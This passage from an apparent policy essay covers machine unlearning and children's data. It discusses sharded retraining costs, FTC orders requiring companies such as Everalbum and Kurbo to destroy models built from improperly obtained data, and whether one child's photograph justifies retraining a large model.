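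The best way to test whether a person's data has been removed is to compare the altered model with one trained without that data. *SHRED* (2026) uses language-model benchmarks that mostly provide such a model, so researchers can check whether the two answer questions and continue passages alike. This works in a laboratory with small models, but a company that could afford to train its largest model again without the data would release that version instead. Even when a second model exists, the comparison is inexact, because training twice on the same data in a different order gives two different models, as *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) points out.

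### Training in parts

A company can reduce the retraining that exact unlearning requires if it plans ahead. In sharded training, it splits the data into several parts and trains a separate sub-model on each, and the product averages the sub-models' answers. If someone refuses the use of her data, the company retrains only the sub-model that used it. *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023) notes that the company can instead drop that sub-model from the average. The paper calls such methods structural because the guarantee comes from how the company trained the model, not from tests for leftover traces.

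The saving shrinks quickly as refusals accumulate. Suppose each person's data sits in one of the S parts and refusals are spread across the parts at random. The probability that one refusal leaves a given part unaffected is 1 − 1/S, so the probability that k refusals all leave it unaffected is (1 − 1/S)<sup>k</sup>. The expected share of parts the company must retrain is therefore 1 − (1 − 1/S)<sup>k</sup>.

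| Refusals in a year | Share to retrain with 20 parts | Share to retrain with 1,000 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 40% | 1% |
| 50 | 92% | 5% |
| 371 | Practically 100% | 31% |

The last row uses the number of people who refused in the British ALSPAC study. With 20 parts, 50 refusals affect 18 or 19 of them, so splitting the data saves only about 8% of a full retraining. That assumes the company handles the year's refusals together. If it retrained after each one, it would redo 5% of the training fifty times, the equivalent of two and a half full trainings. Waiting takes much less computing, but a person who refuses in January stays in the model until December.

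If silence also counted as refusal, ALSPAC would have had to remove 9,358 people, and even 1,000 parts would not have helped.

A company that knows which records came from children, such as Amazon with its children's profiles, could put them all in one of its 20 parts. Handling 50 refusals, or 5,000, would then take 5% of the computation of a full training. The company could run the product on the other 19 parts while it retrained that one, though a speech recogniser might understand children badly in the meantime. This would not work well for scraped pictures, which usually come without ages and may appear in several parts under different web addresses.

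Sharding has drawbacks even if nobody refuses. Each sub-model learns from only a fraction of the data, which does the most harm in large general-purpose models because their abilities depend on the amount of data. The company also has to run every sub-model to produce each answer. Sharding therefore suits a voice recogniser or a face-matching tool better than a chatbot.

### Orders to destroy a model

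American regulators have sometimes imposed the strongest remedy first. The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, had turned on face recognition by default for most users after implying that they could choose, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) reports that the company also allegedly used customers' data to train its face-recognition AI.

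Everalbum settled in 2021 without admitting the allegations. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave it 30 days to delete the photographs and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts. Within 90 days, it had to destroy the face embeddings (numerical descriptions of faces) of everyone who had not expressly consented, along with any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information, which included their photographs. The company had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

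The order let Everalbum keep the embedding of a user who agreed within the 90 days, but it made no such exception for models. An exception would hardly have been workable, because a model trained on many people's faces cannot be divided between those who agreed and those who did not.

Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that the order made Everalbum "forfeit the fruits of its deception". The World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit research group, argued that a company that keeps a model built through misconduct also keeps the gains from that misconduct. *Real Risks of Fake Data* (2024) adds that the threat of losing a vital asset deters companies more than a fairly small fine does.

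The children's case followed a year later. Kurbo, a weight-loss app owned by WW (formerly Weight Watchers), was marketed to children as young as eight and recorded their food, activity and weight. The government alleged that the app's sign-up page encouraged younger children to claim to be over 13. According to the FTC, hundreds of users did so and kept their access even after changing their birth dates to show they were younger.

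WW and Kurbo paid a $1.5 million penalty in March 2022. They had to delete data they had collected from children without proper notice and consent, unless the parents now agreed to let them keep it. They also had to destroy any models or algorithms built from that data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* identifies this as the first such order in a children's privacy case. But the government never alleged that Kurbo had trained an algorithm on the data, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that nobody had identified a model to destroy. The order may have destroyed only the records. A year later, the government let Amazon keep existing products even though it had trained Alexa on children's recordings.

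Companies can take years to delete a person's data and the models trained on it. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave the AI company Clarifai nearly three million users' photographs without telling them. The FTC settled with OkCupid in March 2026, and in April Clarifai certified that it had deleted the photographs, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). Clarifai also told a member of Congress that it had deleted the models trained on them. It was not accused of wrongdoing and did not say how long it had used the models. After a similar 12-year delay, a child photographed at six would be 18.

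### Why a general-purpose model is different

The order against Everalbum covered face-recognition technology the company built from its own users' pictures, so the people it had wronged had supplied much of what made the technology work. A general-purpose model learns from billions of items from many sources, most of which have nothing to do with any one violation. If a regulator applied the order's words "in whole or in part" literally to such a model, the entire model would have to be deleted because of one unlawfully obtained school photograph.

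Removing the data would also burden everyone who uses the model, including hospitals and schools. Regulators seem to accept that they lack a workable remedy. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) said in October 2026 that current training practices for these models "present technical challenges" for compliance with data protection law, and that it had raised this with the government (Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*). Slaughter and May reported that an earlier ICO consultation received no verifiable evidence of practical ways for people to exercise their rights over generative AI.

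A regulator has options short of ordering a whole model destroyed. It could order the company to train the next version from scratch without the data, and set a date for withdrawing the old one. It could also order the company to destroy a smaller component, such as a voice feature built from children's recordings. Either order would take away much of the company's benefit from the data without shutting down the service for everybody.

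### Whether one person's influence justifies removal

People who think removal is unnecessary can point to the evidence on memorisation. One photograph among billions changes a large model very little, and nobody could tell from the model's pictures whether it had trained on a particular person. On this view, retraining because one person refused would waste millions that the company should spend on blocking replicas, which can actually hurt that person.

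Pistilli and Trevelin disagree. They describe a "digital trace" of the person that continues to influence the model's outputs after she withdraws consent. They also point out that further training keeps changing the model, moving it further and further from what she originally agreed to.

The two sides are partly arguing about different wrongs. If the concern is exposure, the risk is low for most children, because it depends on whether anyone could get a child's face or words out of the model. But if a company wrongs a child by using data from her childhood for profit against her will, it does so however little that data affected the model. Similarly, a biobank should not keep a sample after the donor refuses, even if the sample made little difference to the results.

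If one person hardly matters to a model, companies would also lose almost nothing by leaving her photographs out from the start. Hong and colleagues report that image models trained on CommonPool performed similarly on its makers' tests whether or not faces were blurred. Those models match pictures to text, and a portrait generator would presumably need clear faces, but the result suggests that many developers could exclude children's faces without much loss.

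If a million people ask for their photographs to be removed, those photographs may together have taught the model a good deal about what children look like, though no single one did. A company that rejects each request because one person's photographs make no difference would never have to act on any of them.

Retraining a large model immediately to remove an ordinary childhood photograph seems out of proportion. The company should stop using the picture, block replicas if she wants that, and leave the picture out when it next trains a model from scratch, by a date it gives her. She might want the picture removed sooner, but a firm date would stop the company from putting off the removal forever.

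If typing her name produces the same recognisable child four times out of four, the company can no longer say that her data has no influence on the model. It should try approximate unlearning straight away, test the result against a model trained without her data where it can, and keep the block in place in case the model generates her face again.
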